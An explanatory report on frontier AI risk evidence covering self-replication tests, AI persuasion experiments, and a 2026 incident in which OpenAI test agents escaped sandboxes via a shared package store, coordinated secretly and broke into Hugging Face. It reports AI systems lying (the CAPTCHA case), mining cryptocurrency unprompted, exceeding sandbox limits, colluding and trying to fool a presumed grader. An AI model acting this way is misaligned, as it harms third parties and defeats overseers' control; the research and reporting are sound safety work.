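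AISI warned that these results could not show whether open models would also match the later jumps in ability. But it thinks open-weight models could, in 2027, have hacking skills comparable to the Astra models', according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If AISI is right, defenders may have only about a year to use the closed models before attackers have similar models without the safeguards.

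The claim that defenders gain as much as attackers is fairly convincing for a large software company, which can search its own code and fix it quickly. It is much less convincing for a small hospital that depends on other companies' software and has nobody on duty at night. Haigh recommends taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them properly, but a hospital may not be able to do without them.

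## Can AI systems acquire resources, copy themselves and improve themselves?

By late 2026, an AI model in a test could break into a poorly protected server, install a working copy of itself there and have that copy attack the next server, all without human help. It is much less clear whether such copies could pay for their own computers or survive while people tried to delete them. AI companies were also using their models for a growing share of the research that produces better models.

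To achieve autonomous replication and adaptation, one of OpenAI's research categories, an AI system would need to:

1. get money or computing power
2. get a copy of the model and make it run
3. keep the copy running when the rent is due, a machine fails or someone tries to remove it
4. improve, because the defenders' software will keep improving

A system that has only some of these abilities is much less of a threat, since a copy that can't pay for the computers it runs on will soon stop running. Self-improvement is the exception, because a model can help build a better one without leaving its owner's computers.

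### Money and computing power

The smaller models that copied themselves in tests by Air, Volkov and colleagues (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026) run on a single graphics processor, which costs $1–2 an hour to rent. Running each copy continuously would therefore cost about $700 to $1,400 a month.

An AI system could earn the money for computing power or get it by fraud. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic researchers who imagine a model that scams people out of credit for computing power. A system could also avoid paying by taking over other people's computers.

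Software has difficulty holding money in a bank, because banks check who their customers are and can freeze accounts or reverse payments. Cryptocurrency doesn't require identification. Whoever has the secret key to a wallet controls the money in it, and a program can store a key as easily as a person can. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that this removes the point at which governments normally intervene. Generally, nobody can freeze a wallet or reverse a payment, and the public record shows an address instead of a name. Smart contracts, programs that run on the same network as the currency, can also pay a hired helper automatically on delivery, so the helper doesn't have to trust the employer or know that the employer is an AI system.

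An AI system's access to cryptocurrency is an affordance, since its surroundings provide it, although Marino and Juels conclude that access should itself count as a dangerous capability. The ability to open and use a wallet without help is a capability, and some early tests of self-replication checked whether a model could set up a Bitcoin wallet.

Governments still have some control where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, because many exchanges must check their customers' identities. Issuers can also often freeze stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. Marino and Juels point out that users can avoid these controls by using lax exchanges or services that disguise where money came from.

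A careless AI system can also lose money through irreversible payments. One agent, Lobstar Wilde, tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000. An agent that keeps its money beyond the reach of banks can't ask a bank to help recover it after a theft.

These agents had wallets because people provided them. In a more worrying case, researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency (earn it with computing power) without being told to. The incident is some evidence that a system may seek money unprompted, but not that it could earn enough to cover its own running costs.

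### Published weights and guarded weights

How an AI system gets a copy of the model depends mostly on whether the developer has published the weights. If the weights are public, a copy that loses its files can download them again.

An AI system whose weights are guarded has to steal them from its developer to copy itself. The files are large, which makes the theft slow and easier to notice. One of the open models that Air and colleagues tested takes up about 119 gigabytes. The system would also need hardware powerful enough to run the copy.

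*Personality self replicators* describes how an agent could get around the problem by copying itself without copying its model. Agents built with OpenClaw, a framework that helps a model act over long periods, are defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes, over two million times smaller than that 119-gigabyte model. The agent could copy these files to a new computer and keep using the same model over the internet. It would then depend on the model's owner, who could close its account.

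A model with guarded weights could also install an open model as its successor instead of copying itself, though the successor would probably be less capable.

### From single tasks to a whole chain

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran some of the first tests in 2023. It built four agents and gave them twelve tasks like those a self-replicating system would have to do. The agents completed only the easiest ones.

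In 2025, AISI researchers published RepliBench, which has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing a model on new computers, and keeping it there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. But a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on only 7% of them would score above 50%.

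AISI reports that AI models' success rate on tests of self-replication skills rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

A model that does well on separate tasks may still do badly on all of them in a row. Suppose that replication takes five steps and a model succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all five is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328, or about 33%

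This looks reassuring until the model is allowed to try again. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is:

1 − 0.672⁵ ≈ 0.86, or 86%

But real steps are not independent. A model that is good with a command line is likely to do well at several steps, and an easy target may be easy at every step. If the same 80% of runs succeeded at every step, the success rate for the whole chain would be 80% instead of 33%. An early mistake can instead lower the success rate, for example if the model fills up a disk it needs later.

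Repeated attempts are not independent either. If the model's 33% success rate means that it always beats a third of targets and never beats the rest, five more attempts on a target it can't beat will all fail, and they may alert the owner. A system that can choose among thousands of targets is much more likely to succeed, because it can move on to another one.

### The 2026 hack-and-replicate study

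In May 2026, Air and colleagues, working with the research group Palisade, published a test of the whole sequence from break-in to working copy. In each run, an agent on one computer was told to break into a second one. It had to find a flaw in a website on the second computer, get login details and install everything a copy needs: the weights, the software that runs them, and the tools that turn a model into an agent. A run succeeded if the copy answered a request.

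The Qwen models, which have published weights, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models couldn't, because their weights stay with their developers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | What it copied | Runs | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 16% |
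| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 33% |

Claude got better at producing working copies almost entirely because it improved at moving the files and getting the software to work, rather than at hacking. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies, while Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs and produced 29 working copies.

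In Qwen3.5-122B's 47 runs, some steps in the chain failed much more often than others. The model gained full control of the target in 30 runs. It then had to start a second agent to do the copying, and only 15 runs got that far. Of those, 12 found the weights and nine copied them, and all nine copies worked. Starting the second agent had the highest failure rate of any step, stopping half of the runs that reached it.

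Refusals make a large difference, as Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. But they are weak protection, because they were inconsistent and rewording the task could get around them.

The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next reached India. Each copy had to exploit a different flaw, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. A single success doesn't establish how often such a chain would work. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% for the original to 9% for its copy and 6% for the copy's copy. The copies faced different targets and broke in more often than the original had, but then failed more often to install the next model.

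The targets were easy to attack. Each website had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and each stored login details where few real websites would. The researchers also told the agent where to find its target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have a suitable graphics processor, can be reached from the internet and are vulnerable to current open models. Few servers on the internet have such a processor.

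### Could a model live on a television box?

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a model could replicate without such servers. They looked at cheap devices with poor security, such as smart ovens and unbranded boxes that connect a television to the internet, and concluded that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on them.

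A model with 9 billion parameters worked out how to run an AI model on eight of nine types of hardware. A larger model, with 26 billion parameters, ran across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. It was very slow, at 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or about 34,000 a day.

The third test used eight simulated Android devices on a network. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open model to complete the sequence, reaching all eight devices in four of five trials. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many to run on a television box. It ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The devices also accepted connections without a login, so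 Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on real-world success.

No model copied itself in this test. GLM-5.2 was capable enough but too large for the devices, and the models that fit made mistakes when combining the steps. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. That model would still have to fit on the devices and get past ordinary security.

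Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He is largely right about what the model did in the network test. The warning could still be right, because it concerns what happens when one small model can do what now takes a large one.

Experts interviewed for Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* take the warning fairly seriously. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, says he would have expected real cause for worry around the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech also expects self-replicating models to appear but doubts that they will do much that is new. In 2016, criminals used the Mirai software, which involved no AI, to take over routers and cameras and knock large parts of the internet offline. But people had to adapt Mirai to each new kind of chip. Bailey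 thinks AI could take over that work and make attacks cheaper, though he isn't convinced that Anthropic has demonstrated this.

### Large numbers outside human control

A few copies on television boxes would only be a nuisance, but *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes a threat from much larger numbers. In this scenario, AI agents outside human control acquire money and computing power, use them to run more agents, and avoid being shut down. METR found no decisive barrier to large numbers of such agents.

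A population of AI copies grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy before someone removes it, and dies out if the average is below one. A copy that succeeds a third of the time needs more than three attempts to pass that threshold, and one that succeeds 6% of the time needs about seventeen. Air and colleagues report that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so seventeen attempts at that speed would take about 9 to 17 hours. They also cite ten days as the time a typical company takes to notice an intruder, so on these numbers even a 6% success rate would be enough for growth.

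The calculation leaves out much that would slow the copies down. Suitable targets would run out. A 119-gigabyte transfer, or a hijacked graphics processor that is suddenly busy all night, is also easier to notice than quiet spying. If the computer's owner has to pay for the electricity or notices that his own programs have slowed down, he has a reason to investigate.

Even without a decisive barrier, a disaster may be unlikely, because several modest barriers can together stop a system almost as well as a decisive one. A plan with five steps, each 80% likely to succeed, will usually fail. An agent might earn some money, rent a few servers under false names and survive a few investigations, but not do all of this often enough to multiply. METR's conclusion is a good reason to keep testing, since nobody can identify an obstacle that is sure to stop such agents, but it is not an estimate of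 how likely they are to reach large numbers.

Copies would also have to compete for money and computers with legitimate businesses and human criminals, many of whom will have AI systems too, perhaps better ones. This is a strong reason to doubt that copies could earn money legally, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could get it through fraud, where a newcomer doesn't need to offer anyone a better product.

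Another objection is that AI systems may not be inclined to replicate. By 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests. But in one study that Air and colleagues cite, over half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model competing goals for the same piece of software, and that the copies attacked one another with self-replicating programs. Such programs can spread without copying the model that wrote them, so this is evidence that the model was willing to use self-replicating programs, not that it was inclined to replicate itself.

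Misuse is the more immediate risk. Air and colleagues downloaded an open model and told it to spread, and a criminal can do the same.

Anthropic's policy has moved in the opposite direction from these test results. Its early versions required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. The 2024 version made this ability a checkpoint that did not by itself require stronger safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the policy's thresholds, according to Air and colleagues.

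### Improving AI systems

A rogue system would find it hard to train a better version of itself, because training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one. With less computing power, it could improve the tools around the model, or wait for a developer to publish a stronger model and install that. The new model might not share the old one's aims.

AI companies have the computing power that a rogue system lacks, which is why they list automated AI research as a danger in its own right. If models speed up the research that produces their successors, abilities such as hacking could improve faster than companies and governments can prepare safeguards, even without an escape or bad intentions.

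There is good evidence that models can do parts of AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes CORE-Bench, a test in which models try to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is much easier than choosing a worthwhile research question, and Anthropic says that public tests can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development.

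Anthropic's internal figures are more direct evidence. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company added to its software in May 2026, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In a recurring test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* notes that nobody outside the company has audited these figures, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares to the public.

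In September, Anthropic said Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role. Yet the company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which is roughly its threshold for automated research.

These findings can both be true. Suppose that programming takes up half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is:

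1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8

If programming took up half of the time in AI research, to use an invented figure, then eliminating that time would only double the pace. Any other work that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish or deciding what to try next, limits progress in the same way. Progress could accelerate quite suddenly if models learned to do the remaining work, so the fact that the pace hasn't doubled yet is weak evidence about the next few years.

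It is also hard for outsiders to check how close a company is. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey about how the company used its model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also found that respondents to similar surveys are poorly calibrated. The review covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and Anthropic has released much more capable ones since.

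## Can AI systems deceive and manipulate people?

Some of the ways an AI system could get money or computing power, such as fraud, require it to influence people. In text conversations, the best AI systems now change people's political opinions more than champion debaters do. But most of the change fades within months, and nobody has shown that it leads to political power.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

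Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. It becomes manipulation when it bypasses the person's judgement, for example by exploiting shame or fear. Deception means getting someone to believe something false.

Suppose a gym's chatbot is talking to a woman who can't decide whether to join for a year. The chatbot tells her, correctly, that a year costs £300 and that twelve monthly payments would cost £480. This is ordinary persuasion, because it gives her a relevant reason she can check. She then mentions that she is dreading the photographs at her sister's wedding, and the chatbot keeps bringing them up until she is too embarrassed to say no. This is manipulation, even if everything the chatbot says is true. If it also tells her that the offer ends tonight, although the gym plans to keep it all year, this is deception. It is also manipulation, because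 the false deadline stops her from thinking it over.

A human salesman who lied to a customer about how long an offer lasts would need to know what she believes, including that she doesn't know when it ends. He would have to predict her reaction, since she might hurry to sign or might check with the front desk. He would also have to keep his story consistent, so he couldn't mention next month that a friend of hers had got the same price. Shevlane and colleagues include versions of the last two abilities in their entry for deception.

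A language model can reread the whole conversation before each reply, which should make it easier for the model to stay consistent than for a human who relies on memory. The model loses this advantage if a user returns a week later and it has no record of what it told her.

### What really happened with the CAPTCHA?

The best-known lie by an AI system dates from early 2023. In the popular version of the story, OpenAI's GPT-4 couldn't solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it hired a human to solve it and pretended to be blind. *Incident 498* in the AI Incident Database still gives roughly this account.

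The testers' transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that people did much of the work. The testers told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They gave it a debit card, a false name (Mary Brown), and an account on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. A researcher operated a web browser for it, clicking and typing as it instructed.

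The worker opened the account, but another CAPTCHA blocked the login. GPT-4 proposed delegating the puzzle to another copy of itself, which couldn't have seen it either. The researcher replaced this reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

GPT-4 did come up with the lie itself. After solving one puzzle, the worker jokingly asked whether "Mary" was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, which also explained why Mary needed a CAPTCHA service. The worker solved the next puzzle, but the answer came too late to work, and the researcher ended the test.

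A 2023 model could invent a plausible lie without anyone suggesting that it lie, although the testers had already given it a false name. The transcript is weaker evidence that the lie worked, since the worker had solved a puzzle before hearing it and might have solved another anyway. ARC Evals let people help the model because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. The team later became METR. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in which people no longer helped agents that got stuck.

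### AI systems against debate champions

Much better evidence comes from experiments with thousands of people. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and AISI, led three of the largest. The most recent, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

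In the first three of its four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

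| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI systems' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none was higher than the AI average.

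They then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After two four-hour sessions, they did about one point better, which could be chance, but they were still 4.1 points behind.

The AI systems lost their lead over the coached debaters, and tied with them, only when the researchers limited the systems to roughly human length and speed. The systems normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

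The AI systems' speed would also help them in a real online chat, where nobody will slow them down. But the result limits how far we can generalise. An AI system can't say 300 words in a second over the telephone, so its lead there might be much smaller. The chat software also stopped people from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply, and a real campaigner could do both.

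### Raising real money

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to explain what individual donations achieve.

Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude was about three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Most of Claude's lead came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers.

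This is good evidence that AI systems can influence what people do as well as what they say they think. But a £1 bonus received minutes earlier is easy to give away. Canvassers may also normally rely on their voices and faces, which they couldn't use in the experiment.

### What makes an AI system persuasive?

Tailoring arguments to each person seems to add little to AI persuasion so far, though it is a common worry. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average.

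Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

The researchers also built a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the system wrote at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to change it most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which put it level with one version of GPT-4o. A company therefore can't prevent this kind of misuse just by guarding its largest models.

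The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which worked 27% better than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions based on moral values or sympathetic listening did worse than either. The 2026 experiments fit this pattern. Groups of persuaders who made more checkable claims, whether human or AI, generally changed more minds, and the AI systems made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

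In a 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants whose partners made more false claims were hardly more likely to think they had been lied to. In a 2025 study, only 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions, apparently because it was running out of true things to say.

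In the 2025 study, one model was told to make up information and became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the study barely tested whether lying makes a model more persuasive. The larger concern may be that a system can leave people with many false beliefs without any plan to deceive them.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

A campaign usually needs people to do something, such as vote. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to put their names and email addresses to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Conversations with an AI system raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

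The instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Sticking to facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among those who didn't.

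The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. This evidence is limited because all eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a score for changing opinions as a measure of how many people a system could get to act.

### Do conversations add up to political influence?

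*Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The main reason to doubt this risk is that people have to pay attention to a message before it can persuade them. Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to hold a conversation that most voters would never start.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that a campaign would pay $48–74 to persuade one voter with a chatbot, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 by traditional methods. But they thought chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat because traditional campaigns were much easier to expand.

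In a 2025 study with 10,417 people, chatbots were only about as persuasive as videos and campaign advertisements. This seems to conflict with the 2026 results, but the chatbots in the 2025 study typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, while the AI systems that beat the debaters wrote that much in a single reply. The 2025 study also used older models, so its estimate probably understates how persuasive a campaign could now be to the people it reaches.

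The other reason for doubt is that the effects fade. Chen and colleagues found that about 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. In September 2026, the team that had tested the debaters contacted its participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the team could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. It also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

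A rough calculation shows how attention and fading combine. Suppose that a campaign offers a chat to a million voters and 2% accept, which is an invented figure. In one of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, support for a policy rose by about 13 percentage points, so the campaign would gain:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.13 = 2,600 supporters

If 57% of the effect remains after five weeks, about 1,500 of them are left, and if only 15% remains after most of a year, about 400 are. The campaign could therefore win a very close election if it timed the chats well, but it would struggle to change public opinion across a country. Its opponents can also use AI systems, and none of these experiments had two sides competing for the same voter.

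*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will go on consuming little political news, however much AI there is. It predicts larger political effects from cheaper content production, cheaper monitoring, and governments that build their preferred stories into AI models.

Attention may become less of an obstacle, though, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay for its users' attention, and it can decide which positions its model argues for. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading.

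Fading also matters much less when someone acts immediately. A victim who sends his savings to a swindler, or an employee who hands over a password, doesn't undo the harm by changing his mind a week later. These cases require a large effect on one person rather than a small average effect on thousands, and we can learn little about them from the experiments.

Shevlane and colleagues list political strategy separately from persuasion. It involves planning around many actors at once. For example, a minister who needs the votes of two smaller parties has to work out what each wants, which promises would conflict, and how the opposition will respond. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers chose the issue, the audience and the goal, so the AI systems didn't have to do any of this planning.

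Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a model skilled in political strategy might score highly in forecasting competitions about world affairs or political negotiations. A high score would be useful evidence, but many people who predict politics well would make poor politicians. A persuasive model without this skill could work tirelessly on a campaign but not manage it. That may be enough for misuse, because a party or a government can supply the strategy.

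### Why is manipulation so hard to test?

Testers can build a simulated network to find out whether a model can hack, but they need human participants to find out whether it can manipulate people. Those participants should consent, but people who know exactly how a model will try to fool them are much harder to fool. In the 2026 study, participants gave informed consent but weren't told whether their partner was human.

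Testers can't ethically produce the worst harms. They can ask people to give away a £1 bonus, but they can't let a model try to talk someone out of his life savings. Even the mild experiments slightly changed some participants' political opinions for months. The results therefore cover only low-stakes influence on strangers, and anyone studying serious manipulation has to extrapolate from them.

AISI doesn't allow its researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models. The worry about training is reasonable, since the 2025 team trained its own prediction model on 56,283 such conversations. As a result, outsiders can check the calculations but can't read most of what the AI systems wrote.

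Testers have tried to avoid some of these problems by using models in place of people. In one test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, models tried to change how other models voted, and nearly all succeeded more than half the time. This is cheap and harms nobody, but a model that changes its vote may just tend to agree, so the test is weak evidence of how well models would persuade humans. Another shortcut is to ask people how persuasive a message seems. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model, because the ratings rarely match how much a message changes people's minds.

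Some researchers stage situations in which a model might deceive someone. In one, a model playing a stock trader in a simulated company traded on inside information and then tried to cover it up. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) leaves most such demonstrations out of its collection of surprising AI behaviour because it focuses on cases that appeared while researchers were studying something else. Staged tests can show that a model is able to deceive, but they are a poor guide to how often it would in ordinary use. A model might also behave differently if it recognises the test.

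Even a perfect experiment would not settle what counts as manipulation. The scale from 0 to 100 measures how far people change their minds, but not whether a good argument or a false one persuaded them. People could also reasonably disagree about whether it is fair to make 37 claims in 15 minutes. Each claim may be a relevant reason, but nobody can check that many during the conversation.

One possible standard is whether the person would still accept the influence after learning how it worked. The woman at the gym would probably not mind the price comparison, but she would be angry about the false deadline. The standard is harder to apply to the wedding photographs. If she enjoys the gym, she may be glad a year later that the chatbot embarrassed her into joining, and evaluators who asked her then would record no manipulation.

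## Can AI systems escape containment?

Researchers imagined AI systems escaping from computers long before any system could. In the usual thought experiment, a machine far more intelligent than a human runs on a computer with no network connection. It can affect the world only by exchanging text messages with a guard, who has promised to keep it in its "box". The machine could escape by finding a technical flaw that the builders missed, or by persuading the guard to release it, perhaps with a promise, a threat or a lie. Babcock and colleagues wrote their 2017 containment guidelines to block both routes.

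In 2026, AI agents under test at several organisations attacked real computers outside their tests. The test environments were rather different from the imaginary box. At OpenAI, thousands of agents shared an environment, their work required some connection to other computers, and no guard was reading most of what they wrote.

### Two months of warnings

The largest incident ended in July with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's technical report, it began in the spring. OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are supposed to isolate each agent from the internet and from other agents. But the agents could all reach one shared service that stored the software packages they needed for their work.

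On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. It couldn't open the files, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. After searching for a solution for a long time, the agent tried to get online through the package store. It failed, but it left a file in the store. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board.

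The table shows what happened next.

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, one team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Took administrator control of the store | An alert followed the next day, but staff on call advised that the test could continue |
| 4 July | Overloaded the store until it stopped working | Staff discovered the break-in the next day, then rebuilt the store and blocked the known routes |
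| 8 July | Reached the internet again, a day after cyber tests resumed | OpenAI didn't notice until 19 July |

Understanding AI describes OpenAI as completely unaware for most of this period. The technical report, released later, suggests a different problem, since some staff had seen the messages in May but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't understand their significance in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) distinguishes signs that OpenAI missed from signs that it failed to act on. Better monitoring would help with the first kind but not necessarily with the second.

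### The attack on Hugging Face

The July test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to attack a program and retrieve a secret code that proves it succeeded. The instructions told agents to use only one particular flaw, but in many of the programs that flaw can't be used to get the code. The test's creators estimated that roughly 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had ever solved.

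OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95% of those later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions.

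On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the rebuilt store to ask other agents for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret code for any task. They could have submitted these codes and received perfect scores, because OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how the agents had obtained the codes. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and wrongly concluded that there was a second check, which would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool it.

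Some of the agents thought Hugging Face might hold useful information, such as records of earlier ExploitGym attempts. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' working login details exposed on the internet and posted them on the message board. The next morning, the same agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on those servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in, and about 700 took part altogether.

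According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process data sets for Hugging Face's live service. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after getting into the first unit, they had administrator access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems. They also used an account and a program belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

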